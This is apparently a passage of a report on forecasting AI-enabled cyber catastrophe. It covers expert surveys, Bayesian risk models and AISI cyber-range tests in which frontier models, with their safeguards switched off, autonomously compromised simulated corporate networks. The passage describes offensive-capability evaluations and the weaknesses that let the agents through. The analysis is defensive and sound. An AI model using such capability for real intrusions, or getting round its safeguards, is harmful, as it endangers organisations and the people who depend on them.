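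Halstead and Righetti ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute's help to supply numbers for their risk model. Of the 33 people invited, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts responded in July and August 2025, though two of the experts answered a shorter version. A second wave in December and January drew 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research that left out the researchers' own estimates, and were paid about $700 on average. They estimated the capability and willingness of each class of attacker. In the first wave they also estimated the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, the total damage from such worms that year, and the effect of different policies for releasing models. Halstead and Righetti supplied the risk model's damage figures themselves.

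If Elite Exploit Uplift held, the median expert put the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 at 41%, 3.5 times the baseline. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the baseline. Halstead and Righetti therefore say the probability "roughly tripled". Median expected damage from all such worms rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion among experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters. The risk model gave a smaller increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, since it covers only the first attack. The upper bounds of its 90% intervals were ten to a hundred times the lower bounds.

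The comparison behind the tripling is easy to misread. The baseline assumes that AI stops improving, which is different from a respondent's ordinary forecast for 2026. An ordinary forecast would already include some chance that the capability arrives, so the arrival would raise it by less than three times. The identity above shows how much less. The experts' 41% and factor of 3.5 imply a baseline of about 12%. If that is also the chance of a worm without the capability, the update depends on the forecaster's earlier expectations as follows:

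| Chance given beforehand to the capability | Overall chance of a $10 billion worm | Increase once the capability arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 26% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 35% | 1.2 times |

The respondents expected the capability only years later, so they presumably gave it little chance of arriving by the end of 2025. An update close to the full factor would have been consistent with that expectation. A forecaster who has followed AI since then and gives the capability a 50% chance of arriving should multiply the estimate by about 1.6 when it does. The true figure is probably lower, because partial progress in AI would raise the chance of a worm even without the capability.

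Even the factor of three is uncertain because the sample is small. Respondents and researchers roughly agreed on the total risk but disagreed sharply about where it would come from. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that a group of ten experienced hackers would be willing to launch such a worm at 4% a year, while the median expert, from a sample of only four, put it at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. The agreement on the total may therefore be partly due to errors that cancel out.

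A $10 billion worm is also a hundred times smaller than the catastrophe in the worked examples here, so the tripling may not apply to the larger event. Halstead and Righetti take about $150 billion as a rough upper bound on the damage from one worm, so their risk model contains no trillion-dollar outcomes, but their survey includes them. Assuming no further AI progress, the median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in total damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%. Both are close to the starting estimate of 0.1% a year, but they only weakly support it, for two reasons. They include worms made without AI, and Halstead and Righetti find the expected losses calculated from these answers implausible because they are about ten times what the historical record suggests.

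### From benchmark scores to expected losses

The worm study asks about a single capability that is either present or absent. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to make the estimate respond to each improvement in AI. Their project, led from the non-profit SaferAI, used the kind of Bayesian network that Jackson and colleagues recommend. It had six steps:

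1. They chose nine attack scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. These are phishing by amateurs, data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial of service, ransomware against small and against large companies, sabotage of small and of large infrastructure sites, and espionage by a leading state.
2. They split each scenario into four risk factors, which are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Multiplied together, these give an expected yearly loss.
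3. They estimated every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using incident data and case studies, and had a specialist review each model.
4. They picked two benchmarks to stand for AI capability. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws.
5. Experts judged what each factor would become if attackers had an AI able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
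6. The researchers fed these judgments into the network and drew random samples from it, which produced a range of possible losses for each level of AI capability.

Because the factors multiply, modest changes compound. In an invented case, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $200,000 in damage per success, so the expected annual loss is $10 million. If AI raises each of these four factors by a fifth, the loss slightly more than doubles. The chance of success is itself a product, since an attack in the model is a series of steps that must all work. Raising each step's chance of working from 80% to 90% raises an eight-step attack's chance of success from 17% to 43%.

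The network starts with the benchmark score, and arrows lead from it to the factors. Each step's chance of success depends on the score and on the previous step having worked. The program takes all the values in each random sample from one expert, so it combines an expert's pessimistic estimates about attackers with the same expert's pessimistic estimates about damage.

The expert judgments took a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each person. For every factor and task, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Then they discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated the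 values for the other eight scenarios by playing five invented experts, and one human specialist checked its figures for implausible values.

The researchers compared a world without useful AI with two levels of AI capability. The lower level was the best available in October 2025, when the leading models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. At that level, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in phishing by amateurs, and fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the simulated experts, who thought current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a statistical side effect of the narrow ranges the model gave. The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes any attack less dangerous. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did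 not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

The uncertainty is large, and the published ranges understate it because they cover only the middle half of the simulated results. For ransomware against small companies, the human experts' mean increase is above the top of that range, since a few very high estimates pull the mean up. In that scenario, the human experts expected much larger increases than the AI-simulated experts did, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten. The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities, with an average gap under 6%, but the AI's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

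The higher capability level was saturation, at which an AI can reliably do all the tasks in both benchmarks. Expected losses at that level were well above those at the 2025 level, and the human experts' ranges were wider, with more weight on extreme outcomes. Because scores can't rise past saturation, a much stronger model released a year later would get the same score, and the estimate would stay the same even if the danger had grown. The limit on updates also applies here, since once everyone expects new models to score close to 100%, another such score can hardly change the estimate. Someone who relies on a benchmark should replace it with a harder one before this happens, such as a simulated network that an agent must attack from start to finish, and ask the experts again.

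The 2025 scores are already a poor guide to current models. Halstead and Righetti report that when Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which followed within months, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws.

Even with up-to-date scores, Murray and colleagues' models would provide little direct evidence about a trillion-dollar event. They estimate an average yearly loss for each scenario, and the researchers acknowledge that asking experts for averages captures rare disasters poorly. None of the nine scenarios centres on the fifth link in the chain to catastrophe, in which one attack spreads through shared software to thousands of organizations. The researchers also model attackers as having full access to the AI and defenders as not adapting. The results are more useful for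 judging the fourth link, whether an intrusion succeeds, than for setting a likelihood ratio for the whole catastrophe.

### Choosing which signals to watch

A forecaster can think of hundreds of possible signals but has time to prepare for perhaps a dozen. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees are one way to choose which ones. The trunk is the final question, such as whether the catastrophe happens by 2035. Each earlier event splits the tree into a branch where it happens and a branch where it doesn't, and forecasters estimate the probability of the final outcome on both. They can then rank the signals by how much each would change the forecast, taking into account how likely it is to appear. They can also add a second signal to a branch of the first, which lets the tree represent signals that are not independent.

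*CruxBench* applies the same idea to AI models. A model proposes questions, called cruxes, that should resolve before the final one, and it receives credit for the value of the information they provide. The next table compares three invented signals for a forecaster whose initial estimate is 4%. The last column shows the average size of the change in the estimate, in percentage points, weighted by the chance of each result.

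| Signal | Chance if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it is not | Estimate if the signal appears | Estimate if it does not | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pass a demanding test | 60% | 20% | 11% | 2.0% | 3.1 points |
| Agents pass an easy test | 90% | 80% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 0.8 points |
| A very unusual attack succeeds | 5% | 0.1% | 68% | 3.8% | 0.4 points |

The unusual attack has a likelihood ratio of 50 and would change the forecast greatly, but it has only a 0.3% chance of appearing. Agents will probably pass the easy test, and a pass would barely change the estimate, so that test is informative mainly if they fail. The demanding test is the most useful of the three because both of its results are reasonably likely and they lead to different estimates.

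The order of the other two depends on how one measures change. Squaring the changes before averaging them gives the expected improvement in the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy that penalizes large errors heavily. By that measure, the unusual attack moves up to second, almost level with the demanding test. A sensible watch list would therefore include a few rare, decisive events as well as signals likely to be informative this year. Deciding in advance also helps most with rare events, since few people think clearly in the week after a disaster.

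### Whether the ratios are more than guesses

The objection that starting estimates are guesses applies to likelihood ratios too, since no one can count how often a certain test result came before a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues admit that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in real-world risk, so they have to rely on expert judgment. Halstead and Righetti worry that a number can make an estimate look more certain than it is, and that readers may give it too much weight. On this view, updating an invented 4% by an invented likelihood ratio of 3 produces an invented 11%, and it would be more honest to say that the news is somewhat worrying.

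Both groups reply that a verbal judgement such as "somewhat worrying" is also a guess, and a less visible one. Two people can agree on the phrase while one means 5% and the other 50%. If they give a separate number for each step, they can find out where they differ. Halstead and Righetti discovered the disagreement over whether a group of ten hackers would release a worm, with estimates of 4%, 60% and 90%, only because they asked for numbers. Writing guesses down also forces people to make them consistent, as with the forecaster who could not hold that the chance of a pass was both 50% and 21.6%.

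It is less clear how far anyone can check the guesses. Halstead and Righetti point out that their respondents answered hypothetical questions whose answers nobody will ever score. *CruxBench* uses data from a forecasting platform, which shows how far a forecast moved when a crux resolved, but only for the outcome that occurred. In the running example, the 60% describes futures with a catastrophe, so if none happens, nobody will learn whether it was right.

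Unlike the 60%, the 20% can be checked. Because the catastrophe is unlikely, the chance of the signal without it is almost the same as the overall chance of the signal, 21.6%, and we can observe whether signals appear. The 20% also matters more here. If the 60% should have been 40% or 90%, a pass would raise the estimate to 8% or 16% instead of 11%. If the 20% should have been 5% or 50%, a pass would raise it to 33% or only 4.8%. Even raising the 60% to 100% would give an estimate of only 17%.

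It is hard to judge a forecaster's 20% from one result, but easier from a longer record. Of twenty unrelated signals that a forecaster had put at 20% each, about four should appear. If ten appeared, the forecaster's probabilities were almost certainly too low, since ten or more would appear by chance only about 0.3% of the time if 20% were right. Such a forecaster would also have been updating too far after each alarming result, because the limit on each update depends on the probability assigned to the signal. Until a record of that length exists, it is safer to calculate with a range of ratios than with a single one. A forecaster who thinks the ratio is between 1.5 and 6 should say that a pass would raise the estimate from 4% to between 6% and 20%.

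## Reading a test in which an AI agent attacks a whole network

The worked example above used an invented "demanding test" that agents would pass in 60% of the futures with a catastrophe and 20% of the futures without one. To estimate these percentages for a real test, a forecaster has to judge how closely the test resembles an attack on a working organization. If agents can pass it and still fail against almost any company, they will pass nearly as often in futures without a catastrophe as in futures with one, and a pass will hardly change the estimate.

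### Five kinds of test

Isolated puzzles are the weakest evidence. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to exploit a weakness in a small prepared system to find a hidden "flag". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before release, grades these tasks from beginner to expert. No model could solve the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. But a puzzle tests one skill at a time, and an attacker needs many in sequence. In a contest that the training company Hack The Box ran in April 2025, AI teams did about as well as 403 human teams on simple one-step problems, but the humans far outperformed them on the final multi-step ones, according to Help Net Security's *HTB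 AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

Tests on known flaws give the model a vulnerability that researchers have already found, and it has to write a working exploit. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such benchmark, ExploitBench. The model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. This may be because the training data included solutions to older flaws, in which case the 100% partly reflects memorization. These tests also don't measure whether a model can find flaws itself, which GPT-6 Astra can sometimes do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a zero-day in a widely used open-source database system and wrote a working exploit for it.

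A cyber range tests whether an agent can carry out a sequence of attack steps. The agent has to explore a simulated network, break into one machine after another and keep track of what it has learned, sometimes for many hours. In a weakly defended range, the builders plant a route to the goal and leave out most defences, so success shows mainly that the agent can plan and persist. Even public models can now do a good deal of this. Cato Networks, a security company, gave GPT-5.5 a single instruction in a simulated network meant to look like a typical company's, and the agent gained administrator privileges in about 40 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain* reports that Cato's researchers said their observations were not evidence of novel attack discovery.

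A hardened range has the protections of a careful company, and its builders have not planted a route through it. To succeed there, an agent must find its own way through, which is much closer to a real attacker's task than finding a planted route.

Live networks provide the strongest evidence because they have real users, forgotten old systems and staff who may notice an intruder. In a 2025 Stanford University study, an agent called ARTEMIS and ten professional testers searched the same live university network for flaws, and the agent ranked above nine of the ten. The researchers graded the flaws each tester reported and did not require anyone to take over the network, so the results are better evidence about finding openings than about completing an attack. The July breach of Hugging Face also involved a live network, but it was an accident, not a designed test.

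### The Last Ones

The Last Ones was AISI's first test to go beyond puzzles. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit.

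AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The April version had never completed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office network that comes before the industrial equipment.

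Completion rates on a long chain can exaggerate how much a model has improved. If all 32 steps in The Last Ones were equally hard, a model that finishes 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, and one that finishes 60% of the time would succeed at about 98.4%. An increase of about two percentage points in the success rate at each step would therefore double the completion rate. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish about 3% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99.5% would finish 85% of the time. The steps are not equally hard, but the same effect would make any long range look nearly impossible for one model and fairly easy for a somewhat better one.

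An attempt that stops halfway is also hard to interpret. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the record of an attempt does not show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Better software around the model might quickly fix the planning problem, so a stall caused by poor planning is less reassuring than one caused by a lack of skill.

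AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had network access. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI planned to fill these gaps with ranges that had endpoint detection and real-time incident response. AISI's next major result came from a range called Zero Energy, which had endpoint protection but no incident response.

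### How fast the tasks are getting longer

Another way to track progress is to measure how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that models can complete. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues later estimated the doubling time for cybersecurity capabilities at five months.

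Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year if it doubled every eight months, and 5.3-fold if it doubled every five. Models that start at 20-hour tasks would reach 1,000-hour tasks, roughly half a year of one person's work, in just under four years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one. Both projections extrapolate a long way from tasks that are mostly much shorter.

The trend is mainly useful for deciding in advance how surprising a new result would be. Placing Zero Energy on it would require knowing how long skilled humans take to solve that range. The five months AISI spent building the range can't be used instead, because designing a secure network and breaking into one are different jobs.

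### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the range's security architecture.

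Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the technical report's details. The network has three forests of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, one each for corporate systems, management and research. A forest is a self-contained installation, so an intruder who controls one does not automatically control the next. Employees use one login for all the company's services, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Endpoint protection software automatically blocks or flags malicious activity on individual machines. The designers did not plant a route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relaying another outlet's summary, adds that the NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route.

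Each agent started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for the network. Its objective was to gain administrative control of the research forest's Windows systems and prove it by recovering the main administrator account's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that computers store in its place. AISI gave the agents no hints.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Many headlines gave five hours as the time for the attack,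 but a typical run took about three times as long.

AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. This matters because the second route to OpenAI's "Critical" level requires novel strategies against hardened targets. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. That judgement depends on whether Zero Energy counts as hardened, which is debatable for reasons explained below.

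AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress outpaced AISI's forecasts throughout the year, even though AISI kept raising them. A forecaster who keeps revising estimates in the same direction is probably adjusting too little each time, and should expect a model to solve the next hard range sooner than instinct suggests. The next success should then change the forecaster's estimate less.

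The announcement date is also misleading. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so a model that could solve Zero Energy had existed for about three months when AISI published the result. Anyone tracking capability over time should record the result under September.

### Which way each limit biases the result

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. This doesn't distort a measurement of the models' capabilities, but it means the results overstate what an ordinary user of the public versions could do. How much the results matter for the overall risk depends on who can obtain a capable model without working safeguards.

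The lack of human or AI defenders is probably the test's most important limitation, and it made the agents more likely to succeed. Zero Energy had no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's network for intruders, so nobody investigated alarms or disconnected machines. The agents' instructions also gave them no reason to avoid detection, so the test can't show whether they would have tried to evade a competent team or whether they would have succeeded.

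AISI also turned off a group of Windows features, including Credential Guard, because they worked badly with nested virtualization, in which one simulated machine runs inside another. Credential Guard protects stored login secrets, so turning it off may have left open some routes that a well-run company would have closed. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the systems lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy therefore does not meet a strict definition of a hardened target, which requires current patches. Both the disabled features and the missing patches made the attack easier than it would be against a fully protected and patched network. However, the missing patches introduce little bias if the results are applied to companies that take months to install patches.

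The router misconfiguration made entry easier by letting the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI calling this a position of "assumed compromise". The models still had no passwords, but they skipped part of the attack, so Zero Energy was not a full test of an end-to-end intrusion. The result therefore overstates the models' ability to attack from outside a network, but it is much less biased for an attacker who is already inside, perhaps through a fraudulent email. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same setup, its failures suggest that the rest of the attack was still not easy. The mistake is also realistic in one respect, because specialists spent months securing this network and still left an opening that AISI's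 review missed, and ordinary companies surely have such openings too.

The effect of the network's small size is harder to judge. A large company has far more machines to search, which would slow an agent down, but it also has more old systems, more careless users and more mistakes to exploit. Zero Energy was also entirely on-premises, meaning the company ran everything on its own machines. AISI notes that most organizations rely on cloud services to manage identities and security, so a fully on-premises network is now unusual. Attacking cloud systems takes somewhat different skills, and the result provides little evidence for or against an agent having them.

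Finally, recovering one administrator's password hash is a narrow goal. An intruder with that much control could probably steal or destroy a lot, but the test did not require the agents to do either, so counting each success as a completed attack would overstate what they did. The test also provides no evidence about the later steps toward catastrophe, such as the attack spreading to other organizations and victims failing to recover.

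Other conditions held the models back. Mathur reports that AISI ran every test without internet access, so the agents could not look anything up. According to AISI, better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could also have improved the results.

### What 12 successes in 12 show

If a model's true success rate on Zero Energy is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all 12 is *p*¹². This chance drops to 5% when

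*p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. That makes 78% the 95% lower bound for its success rate on this network under these conditions. The table gives 95% lower bounds for the other results.

| Range | Model | Completed | 95% lower bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 9% |
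| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 30% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 76% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% |

Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would lower its bound from 76% to 66%. Mythos Preview's improvement on The Last Ones could be due to chance. If both versions were equally good, the later one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time, given nine successes in their 20 combined attempts. The later version also completed Cooling Tower three times, which is some additional evidence of real progress.

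More runs on Zero Energy would tighten these bounds but add almost no evidence about other networks. All 23 successful runs used the same network, with the same router error and the same missing protections, and repeating the test doesn't average out those features. Suppose AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all the hardened networks in Britain. Solving that one network would then show, at the same 95% confidence, only that the model can solve at least 5% of them. Solving 12 out of 12 randomly chosen networks would raise that figure to 78%. AISI built Zero Energy rather than drawing it at random, so even the 5% has no firm basis. Readers have to judge how typical the network is to decide how far the result generalizes.

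For that reason, one run on each of 12 different networks would have been much more informative than 12 runs on one. But if each network took five months to build, AISI would need five years to build all 12 in sequence.

### A floor and a warning

AISI calls its findings conservative and says they "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reports in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day. In it, deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh warned against taking the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). He added that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

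The two statements are compatible. AISI describes a floor on what the models can do, since more money or better tools could only help them. Haigh warns about how often they would succeed against other organizations, which depends on defences the test left out. A model could do better than AISI measured and still fail against a well-staffed bank.

However, the router error gave the models a better start than AISI intended, so their success rate on the network as designed could be lower than the one AISI measured. The result is therefore a floor only for agents that start from the same position.

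Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could autonomously compromise some share of UK company networks, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He advised organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also advised them to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, patch the rest within hours, monitor them continuously and rehearse recovery. He acknowledged that none of the advice is new, but he considers it much more urgent now.

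An agent that fails against most hardened organizations could still contribute to a catastrophe, because an attacker who wants to cause widespread damage can choose among many suppliers whose software thousands of organizations use. If there were 20 such suppliers and the agent had an independent 10% chance against each, it would get into at least one 88% of the time. In practice, the chances would not be independent, because suppliers share defences and an early attack would alert the others.

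### When something fights back

AISI lists three barriers between its result and a real attack. Frontier models come with safeguards and monitoring, an attacker would first need to get into the network, and the attack would then have to avoid or outpace any security team watching. Zero Energy provides no direct evidence about whether a model can outpace defenders, but the running times give a rough idea of what that would take.

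Suppose that a security team has a 10% chance of noticing and stopping an intruder in each hour of an attack. This figure is invented, and a real team's chance would vary with what the intruder did. An agent that took 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would finish before the team stopped it only about 1% of the time. An agent that took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would finish 20% of the time, and one as fast as the fastest run would finish 57% of the time. Both models succeeded in every completed run, so their success rates are identical, but in this example the faster model is almost 20 times as likely to finish before it is stopped. Completion times will therefore be worth recording even after every new model solves the range.

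Some attacks may leave defenders far less time. The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on an isolated industrial network in its laboratory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The models met all eight objectives, and one began acting in the part of the network that controls the equipment about 16 minutes after breaking through the outer defences. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that firewalls, separated network zones and endpoint tools slowed the models or flagged their activity, but the models often found another way. With the same 10% chance of detection per hour, a 16-minute attack would almost always succeed. However, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so the laboratory was less hardened than its firewalls suggest. Booz Allen also required human approval before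 anything physical happened.

An automated defender could work as fast as the attacker. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by Alias Robotics, describes a defender that closed connections and changed rules during an attack. The company claims that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup, with several setups at 0%. This is a vendor's account of its own product, so it deserves less weight than an independent test. The wide range suggests that the phrase "with an active defender" is too vague for a forecast, because the result depends heavily on how good the defender is and what it has permission to do.

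### Which next results would matter most

AISI plans to test other companies' models, and one of them may well solve Zero Energy. That would attract attention but should barely change a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe risk, because the result is already expected. If a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2035 at about 0.9% and is 90% sure that another model will solve Zero Energy, seeing it happen can raise the estimate to at most about 1%.

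The next version of the range will be more informative. Mathur reports that AISI will isolate the network more strongly and test models starting from outside and from inside it. If models succeed from outside, the router error will no longer be a reason to discount the December result. If they succeed only from inside, the first break-in is still a barrier, and the estimate should fall slightly. If they fail from both positions, that would suggest that weak isolation in the original network explained much of their success.

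Repeated success against a capable human security team that responds in real time would raise the estimate most. Ideally, the agent would start outside each of several different networks, all with current patches and all protections on. Success in an authorized test on the live networks of several companies would be stronger evidence still, though few companies are likely to volunteer. Suppose, for illustration, that such a success by the end of 2027 has a 40% chance if the catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio would be 4, and a success would raise the estimate from 0.9% to about 3.5%.

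If the tests take place and the agents fail instead, the estimate would drop to about 0.6% using the same numbers. The most reassuring result would be for models clearly stronger than GPT-6.2 Astra to solve the undefended network easily but keep failing, even with several times the budget, once a security team responds. That would show that defenders were stopping the agents, whereas failure on both networks could mean that the range was too hard for that generation of models.

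The lack of a suitable test should hardly lower the estimate, so a forecast should state in advance that it is conditional on a completed test. It should also name the models, because a failure against defenders could quickly go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, a July model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but a model released in September solved it in every completed run.

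## Judging who can use the capability

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy with its cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI does not sell it to the public in that form. A test like this helps show whether a capable model exists, which is the first condition for catastrophe. The second is that someone dangerous can use such a model. The same test result can change the risk estimate a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the second condition is met.

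### One result under three kinds of access

Suppose a forecaster starts with a yearly risk of 0.1% and thinks it would rise by 0.4 percentage points if a destructive attacker were certain to have the model without safeguards. The actual increase depends on how likely such an attacker is to get it. The inputs other than the starting estimate are invented.

| Who can use the model | Chance that a destructive attacker gets its full capability | New estimate for one year |
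|---|---|---|
| A few testers | 2% | 0.11% |
| Paying customers, with safeguards | 20% | 0.18% |
| Anyone, by download | 95% | 0.48% |

The test result barely changes the estimate in the first case, nearly doubles it in the second and almost quintuples it in the third.

Who can use a model now matters less in a longer forecast because other developers catch up. If the model is sold with safeguards for seven months and an equally capable one then becomes free to download, the risk over five years is about 2.2%, compared with 2.4% if the model had been free to download from the start. This calculation ignores further progress by attackers and defenders, but it shows why a forecaster needs to estimate how long a restriction will last as well as how strict it is.

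### How developers released the strongest models

Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. According to gentic.news, it gave the model only to partner cybersecurity firms. However, the site dates the launch to late 2025, while AISI dates the model to April 2026.

OpenAI sells its strongest models widely but restricts what they will do. In August it split Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue use general models without the filters that screen cyber requests, and members of Daybreak Red also get models trained for security work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives OpenAI's own figures for a set of sensitive requests. The Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. Removing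 the filters therefore made almost no difference, and the model's trained refusals seem to have blocked most of the requests.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got it first and other paying customers were to follow, except those on the cheapest plan. The general version reviews code for security flaws but refuses to write even demonstration exploits, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI first opened advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, whom it declined to name. Fortune (2026) reports that it planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model would help defenders while limiting misuse. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialized model for defenders that the company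 added on 5 November.

The current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users among those who can use it, along with developers who pay for direct access. OpenAI also tightened access to the more permissive settings. It planned to reduce cyber refusals at launch only for the smaller group with separate approval for Daybreak Red, according to the system card as reported in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

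PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* takes a very different view of the same launch. It argues that OpenAI began selling to the general public capabilities comparable to those it had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier, and that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. The underlying model does have comparable capabilities, but ordinary customers must get past the safeguards to use them, so access depends on how well the safeguards work.

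### OpenAI's evidence for "Critical"

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity on 1 September. Part of its evidence came from a version of ExploitBench that OpenAI rebuilt from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. All 20 became public between June and August 2026, and The Indian Express gives the model's knowledge cut-off as 30 April, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. GPT-6 Astra wrote working exploits for these flaws far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days during the test.

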